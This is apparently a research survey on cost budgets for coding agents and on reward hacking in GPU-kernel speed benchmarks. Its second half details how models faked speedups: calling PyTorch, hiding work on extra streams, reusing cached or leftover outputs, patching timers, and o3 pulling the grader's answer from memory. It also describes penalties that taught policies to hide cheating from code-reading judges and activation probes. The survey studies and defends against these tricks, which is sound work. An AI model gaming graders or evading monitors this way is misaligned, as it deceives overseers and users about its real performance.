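Training is expensive, and a simpler alternative is to write the budget into the prompt. Nabi and colleagues tested this on 136 small program-repair tasks, using a 30-billion-parameter code model without further training. They ran each task four times under each of five conditions. The limit was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two typical attempts. Any extra sentence can change a model's behaviour, so one condition used a placebo, a neutral sentence of similar length stating that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations.

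| Condition | Solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, no extra sentence | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Budget enforced silently | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Budget enforced, with the placebo | 60.7% | 992 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the limit cut the tokens per solved task by a factor of nearly twelve but lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points. Much of the saving probably came from stopping runs that would have failed anyway. Without the limit, 136 of the 544 runs reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and only about 144 runs failed.

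Information about the budget added nothing useful. Stating the budget scored 4.4 points higher than enforcing it silently, but the placebo scored 7.2 points higher. Stating the budget was therefore 2.8 points worse than the placebo (95% interval for the difference, −6.2 to +0.7), and 4.2 points worse with a tighter limit. A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral message.

These tasks were small, and a budget of two attempts leaves little to plan. An agent exploring a large project might make better use of information about its budget. The untrained models of Lamb and colleagues had longer tasks and a running countdown, but they still often exceeded their budgets. They did so less often after training in which exceeding the budget had a consequence. But Lamb and colleagues did not train any agents without the budget messages, so it is unclear how much the messages contributed.

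### One price list

An agent needs a common unit of cost to trade off tokens, tests and time. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces USACOArena, a programming contest where agents pay for their work in credits. Each agent gets 20 million credits for 12 problems. Tokens cost credits according to the model's market price, a test run costs 10 credits, and a hint costs 500 to 1,500. The contest can also charge for time, but the main comparison didn't because network delays differ between companies. The agents were built on models from 2025, saw their spending on every turn, and had no training for the contest.

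Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.0 points on average and spent 13.8 million credits, while GPT-5-Codex scored 9.4 and spent 4.7 million. GPT-5-Codex had the higher best score, 29 compared with 19, but it attempted fewer problems. Halving the budget in one contest lowered Gemini's score from 13.2 to 8.3, and doubling it made no difference. The researchers conclude that the best models are limited more by ability than by budget. Their other results are too noisy to confirm this, since GPT-5-Codex scored 12.0 with the standard budget but 4.3 with either half or double that amount.

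In practice, the agents had a token budget, because the other prices were too small next to the cost of tokens to affect their choices much. A thousand test runs would cost 10,000 credits, or 0.05% of the budget, and Gemini spent only about 2,500 credits per contest on hints.

Using real money avoids this problem and lets working cost and running cost be added together. Suppose a brief session costs $1 and produces a program that costs $0.010 per run, while a longer session costs $5 and produces one that costs $0.008 per run. The extra $4 of work saves $0.002 per run, so it pays off after 4 / 0.002 = 2,000 runs.

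| Runs of the finished program | Brief session, total | Longer session, total | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.01 | $5.01 | Brief |
| 500 | $6 | $9 | Brief |
| 2,000 | $21 | $21 | Equal |
| 10,000 | $101 | $85 | Longer |

The extra work may also fail. If only half of the longer sessions find the faster program, the average saving is $0.001 per run and the break-even point doubles to 4,000 runs.

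A trainer could state the expected number of runs in the prompt, much as Lamb and colleagues state a budget, and charge the agent for the total cost. The reward still needs to depend on correctness and limit the charge. For example, a wrong program could earn 0 and a correct one 1 − 0.5 × min(total cost / cost limit, 1), so a correct program would always earn at least 0.5. With 10,000 runs and a cost limit of $200, the brief session would earn 0.75 and the longer one 0.79. No study described here trained an agent on both costs together, so this design is untested.

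### What a charge on work may suppress

Some of an agent's work is waste. Hu and colleagues examined 1,200 sessions for three habits: rereading code, rewriting nearly identical scripts, and repeating tests when the code hadn't changed. Together these made up 7 to 23% of the cost. The researchers then added seven general principles to the agents' prompts, such as reusing scripts and repeating tests only after a change or new evidence. In six of eight comparisons, cost fell by 8 to 42%, clearly more than the noise. Costs usually changed by more than the three habits alone would explain, partly because the model never has to reread text that doesn't enter the history.

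Repeated tests accounted for at most 5.4% of the cost, so a charge that cuts the cost of testing by much more than that is probably removing useful tests. Some repeats are useful too, for instance when the agent lost part of the output the first time. Success rates barely changed in most of these comparisons, but Hu and colleagues warn that the benchmark's tests may miss newly introduced bugs. An agent that checks its work less could therefore introduce more bugs without lowering its success rate.

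The form of the charge affects how strongly it discourages checking. Suppose an extra check uses 10% of the budget and raises the chance of success from 90% to 93%. Under the straight-line charge from the first action, the check adds a charge of 0.05 but raises the expected reward by only 0.03, so training discourages it. Under the zero rule, the check adds no charge if the agent stays within budget. But if the check would catch a bug that the trainer's tests miss, it earns no extra reward under either rule, and any charge pushes the agent to skip it.

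A limit on turns can also discourage an agent from checking before it acts. In one of Lamb and colleagues' examples, an agent with two of its 15 turns left noted that it could put several delete calls into one step. Under its general instructions, it was supposed to make sure everything was working before any irreversible change. The deletions may well have been correct, and the researchers present the example as good use of a budget. But they don't report how many harmful mistakes agents made, so it is unknown whether tight budgets made such mistakes more common.

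Charging for reasoning could also make an agent's written reasoning less useful to the developers and monitoring systems that read it to find out what the agent is trying to do. The agent might leave out steps that a reader needs, or work them out without writing them down. Lamb and colleagues' token budgets charged for reasoning at the same rate as code, and the prompt asked the agent to think no more than it needed to. Their turn and call budgets did not charge for reasoning, though a separate limit of 512 or 768 tokens applied to it.

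Neither Lamb and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured whether agents ran fewer useful tests after training, or whether people could still follow the agents' reasoning. Li and colleagues found that their agents still moved from inspecting files to executing commands as a session went on, but this finding does not separate tests from other commands. In the closest experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied the price of a test in USACOArena. Gemini scored 13.2 at the standard price of 10 credits, 10.7 when tests were free and 9.7 when they cost 1,000 credits. Because the score fell whether the price was raised or lowered, the differences are more likely to reflect noise than the price. The published results also don't include how many tests the agents ran.

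Until better evidence exists, a designer can leave written reasoning out of the charge. In the sessions that Li and colleagues measured, everything the model wrote made up about 9% of the bill, although text that stays in the history also adds to later reading costs. An agent that isn't charged for reasoning could waste tokens on it, so a generous separate limit is still useful. The designer can also give tests a free allowance and charge only for repeating the same test on unchanged code. The trainer should log the number of tests per session and run a sample of the finished programs against stricter tests that weren't used to calculate the reward.

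## How a program can look fast without doing the work

A speed reward depends on measuring whether the program's output is right and how long the program took. A program can earn an undeserved reward by corrupting either measurement. In a simple case, the program crashes early to avoid a penalty for running time, but a large penalty for failure stops this. The harder cases are clearest with GPU kernels, where each task comes with a PyTorch program that already gives the right answer, so a new kernel is useful only if it is faster.

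### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that translates PyTorch code into kernels for Nvidia GPUs and then speeds them up by trial and selection. The company claimed its kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The typical gains in its technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), were much smaller. The new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, and the median speedup was 1.52 on those tasks and 1.34 on all 250. Speedups of 50 or more came from a few operations.

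Outside users then tested the published kernels. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Another, who posts as main_horse, helped show that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI apologised, said the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks, and tightened its evaluation. In *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme quotes Ha's preliminary estimate that the true gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level".

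The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports results for a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The system's average speedup was 3.13×, or 1.49× without the tasks the researchers considered contaminated.

Cheating explains only part of that drop. The researchers excluded about 90 tasks, most of them because a language model had judged the PyTorch program inefficient. One such program multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix in full, although multiplying each row of the second matrix by a single number gives the same result. The system's kernel does that and runs 51 times as fast. The kernel is correct for every input, so the speedup is real, but most of it comes from the inefficiency of the PyTorch program.

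A second kernel, 124 times as fast as PyTorch, returns the same constant for every input. Near its end, the task applies softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, to a list containing a single number. The result is always 1, and the remaining steps only turn that 1 into another constant, so the kernel's answer is correct but the task is useless as a test. The fault in both cases is in the task, though the researchers present both programs as cheating kernels. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* repaired tasks like the second one by reordering their operations so that the output depends on the input.

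### Programs that leave the work to PyTorch

The simplest trick is to call the PyTorch operation that the kernel was supposed to replace. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, met several versions of it while training GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPUs. Their reward for a correct kernel is:

reward = σ(1 + speedup − 1.8)

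Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The speedup is relative to TorchInductor, the compiler behind torch.compile. A kernel that only matches the compiler's speed gets a reward of σ(0.2), or 0.55. A program that calls PyTorch and adds a pointless kernel might run at 95% of that speed and still get 0.54, more than half of the maximum reward, without any speedup. A kernel that does the work itself but has a small bug gets 0.

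Tehrani and colleagues identified six types. Their first defence, static reachability analysis, examines the code without running it. It starts at the program's entry point and follows every name the code refers to. The program gets no reward unless this search finds at least one kernel. The last column of the table follows from that description.

| Type | What the program does | Stopped by the reachability check? |
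|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch and has no kernel of its own | Yes |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Yes |
| Identity kernel | Calls PyTorch, then copies the result with a kernel | No |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels only to add zero or multiply by one | No |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | No |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | No |

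A ghost optimisation passes checks because the kernel's name appears in the code, even though the program never runs that line. Tehrani and colleagues use a second language model to judge such cases.

Checks during the run are more direct. A GPU profiler lists every kernel that ran and how long it took, which reveals branches that never run and cases where PyTorch did nearly all the computation. The trainer can also overwrite the kernel's result with random numbers. If the program's final answer stays the same, the program didn't use the kernel's result.

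With these defences in place, training raised the share of correct kernels on 264 tasks from 43.7% to 77.0%, with one attempt per task. The share that beat TorchInductor rose less, from 14.8% to 21.8%. The researchers attribute the smaller rise partly to a reward that favours correctness.

### Why training can reinforce copying

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write CUDA kernels. A correct kernel received a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup over ordinary PyTorch, and a wrong one received 0. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch program. Sometimes it wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. According to the researchers, this happened because a weak model seldom writes a correct kernel, so the copies are the only attempts that score, and GRPO reinforces them disproportionately.

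A copy runs at the reference's speed, so it earns 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. The table shows the copy's advantage in three groups of 16 attempts, calculated with the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation.

| The other 15 attempts | Advantage of the copy | Advantage of each honest correct kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 15 failures | +3.87 | – |
| 8 correct kernels at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed, 7 failures | +1.61 | +0.77 |
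| 8 correct kernels at 1.5 times PyTorch's speed, 7 failures | +0.36 | +0.94 |

When every honest attempt fails, training reinforces only the copy, and does so about ten times as strongly as when half of the attempts are correct and fast. Without the division, the ratio would still be about four.

In the middle row, genuine kernels that run slower than PyTorch earn less than a copy, so a model that has just learned to write correct kernels still has a reason to copy. Giving copies a reward of 0 fixes the problem in the second and third groups. In the first group, it makes all 16 rewards equal and leaves nothing to learn from, so a weak model needs another kind of help. Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model, QwQ-32B.

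The stronger model did this more subtly. On tasks that chain several operations, it wrote kernels only for the easy ones, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and left the convolution, the part worth optimising, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave a score of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's neural-network functions. They also banned the Python keywords the model had used for fallbacks and for inheriting the reference's code. Such bans take almost no compute to run, but they reject some legitimate programs and can miss a library call under another name.

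The trained model, Kevin, solved 82% of 100 new tasks, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B, and its mean speedup was 1.10, compared with 0.53. These figures use the best result from 16 sessions of eight tries each, and the mean speedups count unsolved tasks as zero. The explanation for the copying fits both the arithmetic and the change of model, but the two models differ in much more than their success rates, so comparing them is not a clean test of that explanation.

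### Work outside the timed window

Other tricks leave the program's answer correct but corrupt the timing measurement. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of them. The benchmark, from researchers at Nvidia, has 235 kernel tasks drawn from 124 AI models. When the researchers set agents to optimise the kernels, their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

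| What the checks found | Submissions | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Less precise arithmetic than the task required | 259 | Tighter limits on error |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | Compare the functions' memory addresses before and after the run |
| Work hidden in a second GPU queue | 100 | Forbid extra queues |
| A stored output returned again | 67 | Copy the inputs to new addresses before each run |
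| Other tricks | 29 | Count threads, repeat the correctness tests, have a language model review the code |

The counts cover only what the checks caught.

Lin and colleagues sort the tricks into three types: concurrency exploits, state caching and environment manipulation. Concurrency exploits run work where the timer does not record it, such as on a second CUDA stream (a queue of GPU work). The evaluation therefore forbids extra streams, counts the program's threads, and waits for all GPU work to finish.

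A program can also return a placeholder that does the calculation only when something reads it. The correctness check is the first to read it, after timing has ended, so the measured time excludes the calculation. Requiring the program to return an ordinary PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers already in memory) prevents this.

The ban on streams also rules out some legitimate programs that use them to run independent operations at the same time. Lin and colleagues accept that submissions may be unable to match a baseline that runs operations this way, because large kernels usually gain little from running concurrently.

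CUDA can record a series of GPU operations and replay them later with less overhead. One program used this feature but ran its kernel on a different stream from the one being recorded, which could have been an honest mistake. The first pass wrote the correct answer to the output memory, but the recording stayed empty, so every timed replay did nothing. The trainer can catch this, whether or not it was deliberate, by filling the output memory with random numbers before each timed run and checking the output afterwards. Both steps happen outside the timed window, so they do not distort the measurement.

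### Results left over from an earlier run

A timing test repeats the same calculation many times. Lin and colleagues use 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs in each of three trials. A program can look fast if it stores its first answer and returns it in later runs. To prevent this, the evaluation copies the inputs before each run and shifts their memory addresses by 256 bytes, so a program cannot recognise them by address. It also repeats the correctness test with several sets of random inputs, which catches programs that stop calculating after passing once.

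The copies still contain the same numbers, so a program could recognise an input from a few of its values. Lin and colleagues rely on a language model that reads the code to catch such cases. Changing the values before every timed run would be a stronger defence, but generating new inputs and reference outputs takes extra time.

The evaluation also clears the GPU's cache before each timed run by overwriting a 256-megabyte block of GPU memory. Otherwise, even a kernel that does all its work could look too fast, because it could read data left in the cache by an earlier run. The GPU used here, a B200, reads from its main memory at 8 terabytes a second, so a kernel that reads 80 megabytes from there normally needs at least 10 microseconds to fetch them.

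Sometimes a kernel can pass by reusing the result that the reference program left in memory. Baronio and colleagues found that KernelBench ran the PyTorch reference first and then released its output memory, which the tested kernel often received for its own output. The correct answer was still there, so a kernel that calculated only part of the output, or none of it, could pass. They fixed this by running the tested kernel first. Sakana AI's evaluation seems to have had a similar flaw, since Halfacree describes kernels that reused results from an earlier PyTorch run.

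Garbage values in memory can also happen to pass a check. *Case Study* (2026), by Wafer, a company that works on AI-written kernels, describes a kernel that appeared to be 104 times as fast as PyTorch while reading garbage. It passed every check until the company added a determinism check, which requires the same input to give the same output each time.

Loose error limits make such accidents more likely. Tehrani and colleagues accept an output if every number in it differs from the reference by less than 0.001. The task in Wafer's example ended with a softmax. The outputs of a softmax over 10,000 numbers average 0.0001, so a program that returned only zeros could pass under that limit. Scaling the error limit to the size of the expected numbers avoids this, as does dropping tasks whose outputs are all close to zero.

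### Changes to the grading environment

Submitted code usually runs in the same process as the timer, so it can replace the timing function with one that returns a smaller number. Lin and colleagues record the memory addresses of the important functions and check after the run that the addresses have not changed. They also run each submission in its own process so one program cannot affect the grading of the next.

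A clock outside the process that runs the submitted code can check the times a program reports. If a program reports 5,000 runs of 0.1 milliseconds each, the runs should take half a second, plus a known overhead for preparing the inputs. A total of 10 seconds means the reported times are wrong. The expected outputs are also safest where submitted code cannot read them.

Some submissions contained precompiled machine code stored as text, which defeats any check that reads the source. A trainer can refuse programs that load compiled code from anywhere except the approved compiler.

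### Results faster than the hardware allows

All these checks look for a particular trick. A different kind of check asks whether the reported time is physically possible, and so needs no knowledge of the method. A GPU has a maximum rate of arithmetic and a maximum rate of moving data, which together set a lower limit on the running time:

shortest possible time = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / peak memory rate)

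The Stanford lab calculates the minimum time an H100 GPU needs to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The standard method takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. At the H100's peak of 990 trillion operations a second, that takes 0.14 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes longer, so the minimum is 0.14 milliseconds. A kernel timed at 0.05 milliseconds would need nearly three times the GPU's peak arithmetic rate, so either it skipped some of the work or the timing is wrong.

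Lin and colleagues calculate such a limit, which they call the speed of light (SOL), for every task, and use it to score correct kernels:

SOL score = 1 / (1 + (kernel time − limit) / (baseline time − limit))

If the baseline in the example takes 0.28 milliseconds, a kernel that matches it scores 0.5, one that takes 0.21 milliseconds scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. The impossible time of 0.05 milliseconds would score 2.8. A trainer who used the formula as a reward without a check would therefore give the highest rewards to the most blatant fakes. Lin and colleagues send any result faster than the limit for inspection.

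Unlike plain speedup, the score also shows how much room for improvement remains. Some kernels in the study were 10 times as fast as PyTorch but still more than 10 times slower than the limit. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the score and the share of the possible improvement that a kernel achieves. This correlation is not independent evidence for the score, because when the PyTorch program is the baseline, the score equals 1 / (2 − share) by definition.

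A runtime below the limit is strong evidence of an error, but the error can be in the limit itself. The calculation uses the sizes of the inputs and ignores their values, so in the diagonal-matrix task, a legitimate kernel that scales each row could beat a limit based on the full multiplication. A kernel that uses lower-precision arithmetic can also beat a limit calculated for higher precision.

Most fake speedups can stay within the hardware limit. The median score of the agents' kernels was 0.73, so about 37% of the gap between baseline and limit was still open. A cheat that appeared to close half of the remaining gap would look like a good optimisation. The hardware limit therefore catches extreme speedups, such as a hundredfold gain over a reasonable baseline, but the other checks have to catch moderate ones.

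### Cheating and legitimate specialisation

Many real optimisations also depend on knowing something about the input. On one task, Kevin wrote the convolution's window size into the code as a constant. The compiler could then unroll the loops (write out their steps one after another), and the speedup rose from 1.19 to 1.93. The task fixed that size, so anyone who uses the kernel as specified gets the same benefit. A program that returns an answer stored from the timing test doesn't help its user, because real inputs will be different.

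A workable test is therefore whether someone who runs the program under the stated conditions would get both the right answer and the measured saving. For this to work, the task must state the conditions. In their revised paper, Lange and colleagues took kernels tuned on one input size and ran them on others. The kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while those for a block of the image-recognition network ResNet kept it. Neither result shows cheating, since the kernels had been optimised for a single size, but a user with varied inputs would care about the difference.

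Reduced numerical precision is the most disputed case. It accounted for 44% of the submissions that Lin and colleagues rejected, yet they allow it when the input and output formats are correct and the errors stay within tight limits. Whether the same change counts as cheating or as a good optimisation can therefore depend on the error limit in the task description.

The designer should settle these points in writing before training starts:

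- the range of input sizes, and how often each size occurs
- any structure in the values that the program may rely on, such as a diagonal matrix
- the number formats and the largest acceptable error
- which library functions the program may call
- whether it may keep results between calls, and whether set-up time counts
- which processors, threads and streams it may use

The tests then have to match the description. If the task allows any size from 128 to 8,192, the trainer should time the program on several sizes from that range and weight the results by how often each size occurs. It should choose new sizes each time so that the model cannot tune its code to them. SOL-ExecBench typically uses about 16 sets of sizes for each task. If an input is outside the range, the program should stop with an error, because a wrong answer could go unnoticed.

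Designers need to settle the purpose of the training before they decide whether a program may call a library. Kevin's base model broke its instructions when it left the convolution to PyTorch, because the aim was to train a model that writes kernels. For a customer who only wants a faster program, the library's convolution may well be the best choice.

Even a careful task description can be ambiguous. Before releasing their benchmark, Lin and colleagues ran an optimising agent on every candidate task and removed those where it could gain speed by exploiting an ambiguity. A trainer can run the model on the training tasks in the same way before training begins, then repair or drop those where its best scores come from exploiting the wording.

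## Catching faked savings that fixed checks miss

A fixed check stops only tricks that somebody has already found, and a model can keep finding new ones during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model to speed up GPU programs and first scored it with KernelBench's own timer. Of the model's 250 programs, 82 hid work from the timer in extra GPU queues, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. The researchers then fixed the timer. Nobody noticed another trick, delaying the calculation until the timing had ended, until GitHub users spotted it. The paper's main result is now a mean speedup of 3.12-fold and a median of 1.42-fold.

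A capable model can also find such tricks without any training on the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes tests of o3, then a leading OpenAI model. When asked for a fast GPU kernel, o3 wrote a program that searched the running Python process for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that. The program also disabled the function that makes the timer wait for the GPU, so it seemed to take almost no time. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks, but the rate was more than 43 times as high on a set of research-engineering tasks. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the second set.

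Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference in METR's tests. In a small replication, o3 was asked to speed up a script that trains a model, and it could fake the speedup by copying the finished model and skipping the training. It cheated in all ten runs, and clearer instructions did not help. When warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, it cheated in three runs out of ten. A warning is worth adding, but three in ten is still far too many for training, and the result may not hold for newer models.

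### Tests that play no part in the reward

A model cannot tune its programs to a test that it never sees and that never affects its reward. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents visible tests for each feature of a large program and held back tests that combine the features. They measure gaming as a gap:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

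The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores alone would have revealed nothing. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. In the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size.

A gap can come from an ordinary bug, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any gap as reward hacking. A program written with no intent to cheat can handle each feature correctly and still fail when two are used together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were plain mistakes.

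Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, checked suspicious programs by hand. They held back up to ten tests for each of 154 hard competition problems. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, six programs written by the agent Claude Code passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Four of the six had hard-coded answers or used a shortcut that does not solve the general problem, and the other two were honest attempts. Three more shortcut programs passed every test. Some of the false alarms in the study were correct programs that were too slow for the largest input, which happened to be held out. An audit of a speed reward should therefore record timeouts separately from wrong answers.

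A similar comparison works for running times. The trainer can time a sample of programs on new inputs of the same sizes, using a separate timer in a separate process. If a program was 5 times as fast as the reference during training but is only 1.1 times as fast in this test, its advantage came from something in the training set-up.

### A second model that reads the code

Another language model can judge how a program became faster, which tests cannot do. Shetty and Jain (2025) built HackDetector to do this for GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software projects. For each patch, GPT-5 receives the relevant tests, the human expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric for distinguishing real improvement from gaming. It gives several independent verdicts, each with reasons. HackDetector adopts the majority verdict and uses the share of verdicts that agree with it as a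 confidence score.

On average, HackDetector flagged 30% of a model's solutions as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests caught only about two fifths of the hacks. Some hacks stored the results of earlier calls, and others were fitted to the test inputs or deleted features to save time. These figures date from November 2025 and cover models such as o3, so they are a poor guide to how often current models cheat.

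The hack rate fell as Shetty and Jain raised the speedup a patch had to reach, because many hacks were crude and gave little speedup. But the rate is a share of all attempts, and some legitimate patches also fail a stricter threshold. The share of hacks among rewarded patches, which is what matters in training, may fall much less.

Voting removes only some of the errors. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But five verdicts from one model are not independent. If GPT-5 does not recognise a certain trick, all five verdicts will probably be wrong, and the confidence score will be 100%. Using different models as judges should help. Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of the hacks it detected, which exposes false alarms but not the hacks it missed.

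Gabor and colleagues found that language-model judges were highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests added little. They spot-checked a few of the unflagged programs and assumed the rest were honest, so they may have overestimated the share of hacks the judges caught.

### Alarms on sudden jumps

Having a model read every program in training takes a lot of compute, so CUDA-L1 uses a reward-checking model only when the reward jumps. This model reads the new program alongside the three most similar cases from a growing database of known cheats, which makes variants of those cheats easier to recognise.

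CUDA-L1 also times a program on a second GPU of the same type if its speedup exceeds 3x or is more than twice the previous best. The system accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This catches faulty measurements, but a program that gets a false speedup by exploiting how it is timed will get one on both GPUs.

A third defence limits the damage from cheats that get through. The trainer converts each reward into standard deviations from the group's mean and clips the result to between −1.5 and +1.5. If seven programs match the reference's speed and an eighth appears 60 times as fast, the eighth would score +2.65, which clipping reduces to +1.5. Training still reinforces that program more than any other in the group, so clipping slows the spread of a cheat but doesn't stop it. Li, Wang and colleagues justify the limit by saying that a speedup of 1.5 is already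 substantial, but the limit applies to standard deviations, not speedups.

An alarm of this kind misses any cheat that gains only 10%. It also flags genuine improvements, such as CUDA-L1's code for the diagonal-matrix task described in the previous section, which is 64 times as fast as the reference.

METR compared alarms on high scores with a model that read transcripts of the runs. Both produced so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose runs for people to review. On one set of runs by an older model, both methods caught the same two real cheats, the transcript reader caught two more, and the score alarm caught one more. If the methods were independent, multiplying their counts and dividing by the overlap would give an estimated total of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cheats, one more than the five they caught. The estimate is rough because the counts are tiny, and it could well be too low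 because obvious cheats tend to trigger both methods. A trainer who runs two different detectors can make the same estimate with much larger counts.

### Attacking the grader first

A designer can also look for flaws in the grader before an agent finds them during training. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass the grader without solving the task, and a fixer edits the grader to block the attack. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the edit only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats, and tasks that use the same grading code share fixes.

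Unlike the model in training, the hacker can read the grader's code. This access helped on a task where the grader calculated speedup by dividing the reference program's run time by the candidate's. The hacker found the reference program in memory and made it do useless work before each timed call, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862x. None of 49 attacks by a stronger model that could not read the code used this trick.

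The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model. The researchers tested the repaired KernelBench grader against stronger models, and the success rate of attacks fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These zeros are only limited evidence that the repaired grader is secure. The strong models wrote their attacks once, and the researchers scored the same programs against each version of the grader, so the attackers couldn't respond to the repairs as a policy in training could over thousands of attempts. An attack also counted as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12, so a fake speedup of 3 counted as blocked. With 49 attempts per model, zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The hacker that could read the code was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

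Repairs to a grader can also block honest work. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution in place of the solver. The reference solution never loads custom GPU code the way the task instructions recommend, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method, and the final grader rejected every honest program. After the fixer relaxed two rules, the grader accepted 92% of Claude's honest attempts and 98% of Gemini's, and still blocked all the attacks.

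On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, the attack rate fell only from 39% to 17%, and the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. Some flaws in these tasks can't be repaired. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the result the grader checks is the same after an ordinary deletion.

### What false alarms do to the reward

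If fakes are rare, subtracting a penalty whenever a detector flags a program can penalise more honest attempts than fakes. Suppose that 2% of attempts are fakes, and that the detector flags 95% of fakes and 5% of honest attempts. Among 1,000 attempts, it flags 19 of the 20 fakes and 49 of the 980 honest attempts, so 72% of the penalties fall on honest attempts. Among these, unusual, very fast programs are probably penalised most because they look most like fakes, even though a speed reward is supposed to encourage them.

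Whether cheating still pays depends on how hard the task is. Let d be the share of fakes that the detector flags, f the share of honest attempts that it flags, and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. If a pass earns 1, a flag subtracts 1 and a fake always passes the tests, the average rewards are:

faking = 1 − d

honest work = s − f

Honest work therefore pays better only if d − f is greater than 1 − s.

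The figures in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) fit this rule. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the test function. About 35% of honest attempts succeeded, so d − f had to exceed 0.65. A detector that is right 90% of the time on both fakes and honest work gives d − f = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is enough. With that detector, honest work earned about 1.25 on average on their reward scale, and cheating earned 0.8.

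A strict speed requirement makes this much harder. With the pass mark from the earlier example, only 8% of attempts are both correct and fast enough, so d − f would have to exceed 0.92. With the 90% detector, faking earns 0.10 and honest work −0.02. Doubling the penalty would give honest work the higher reward again, at −0.12 against −0.80 for faking, but Wong and colleagues found that frequent or heavy penalties encourage a model to evade the detector. Adding easier problems raises s instead, and this reduced cheating in their experiments.

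### Penalties that teach concealment

The calculation above assumes that the detector's errors are random. Real detectors' errors follow patterns that a policy can learn. Wong and colleagues penalised cheating with two real detectors: a language model that read the code, and a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations). Most of these training runs still ended in cheating. Simulated detectors with random errors and only 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

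The policy's cheating programs changed in ways that misled the language model. The share of these programs with an explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored training to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. When trained against the probe, the policy first used kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activations shifted, which lowered the probe's scores.

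Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, got a much better result with a detector that also reads internal activations. Using it as a penalty in GRPO cut cheating among passing solutions from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector's accuracy stayed high throughout training. They trained it on more than 130,000 attempts by the same model at the same kind of task, whereas Wong and colleagues trained their ordinary probe on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from their own environment, it suppressed cheating too, although the activations still shifted in new training runs.

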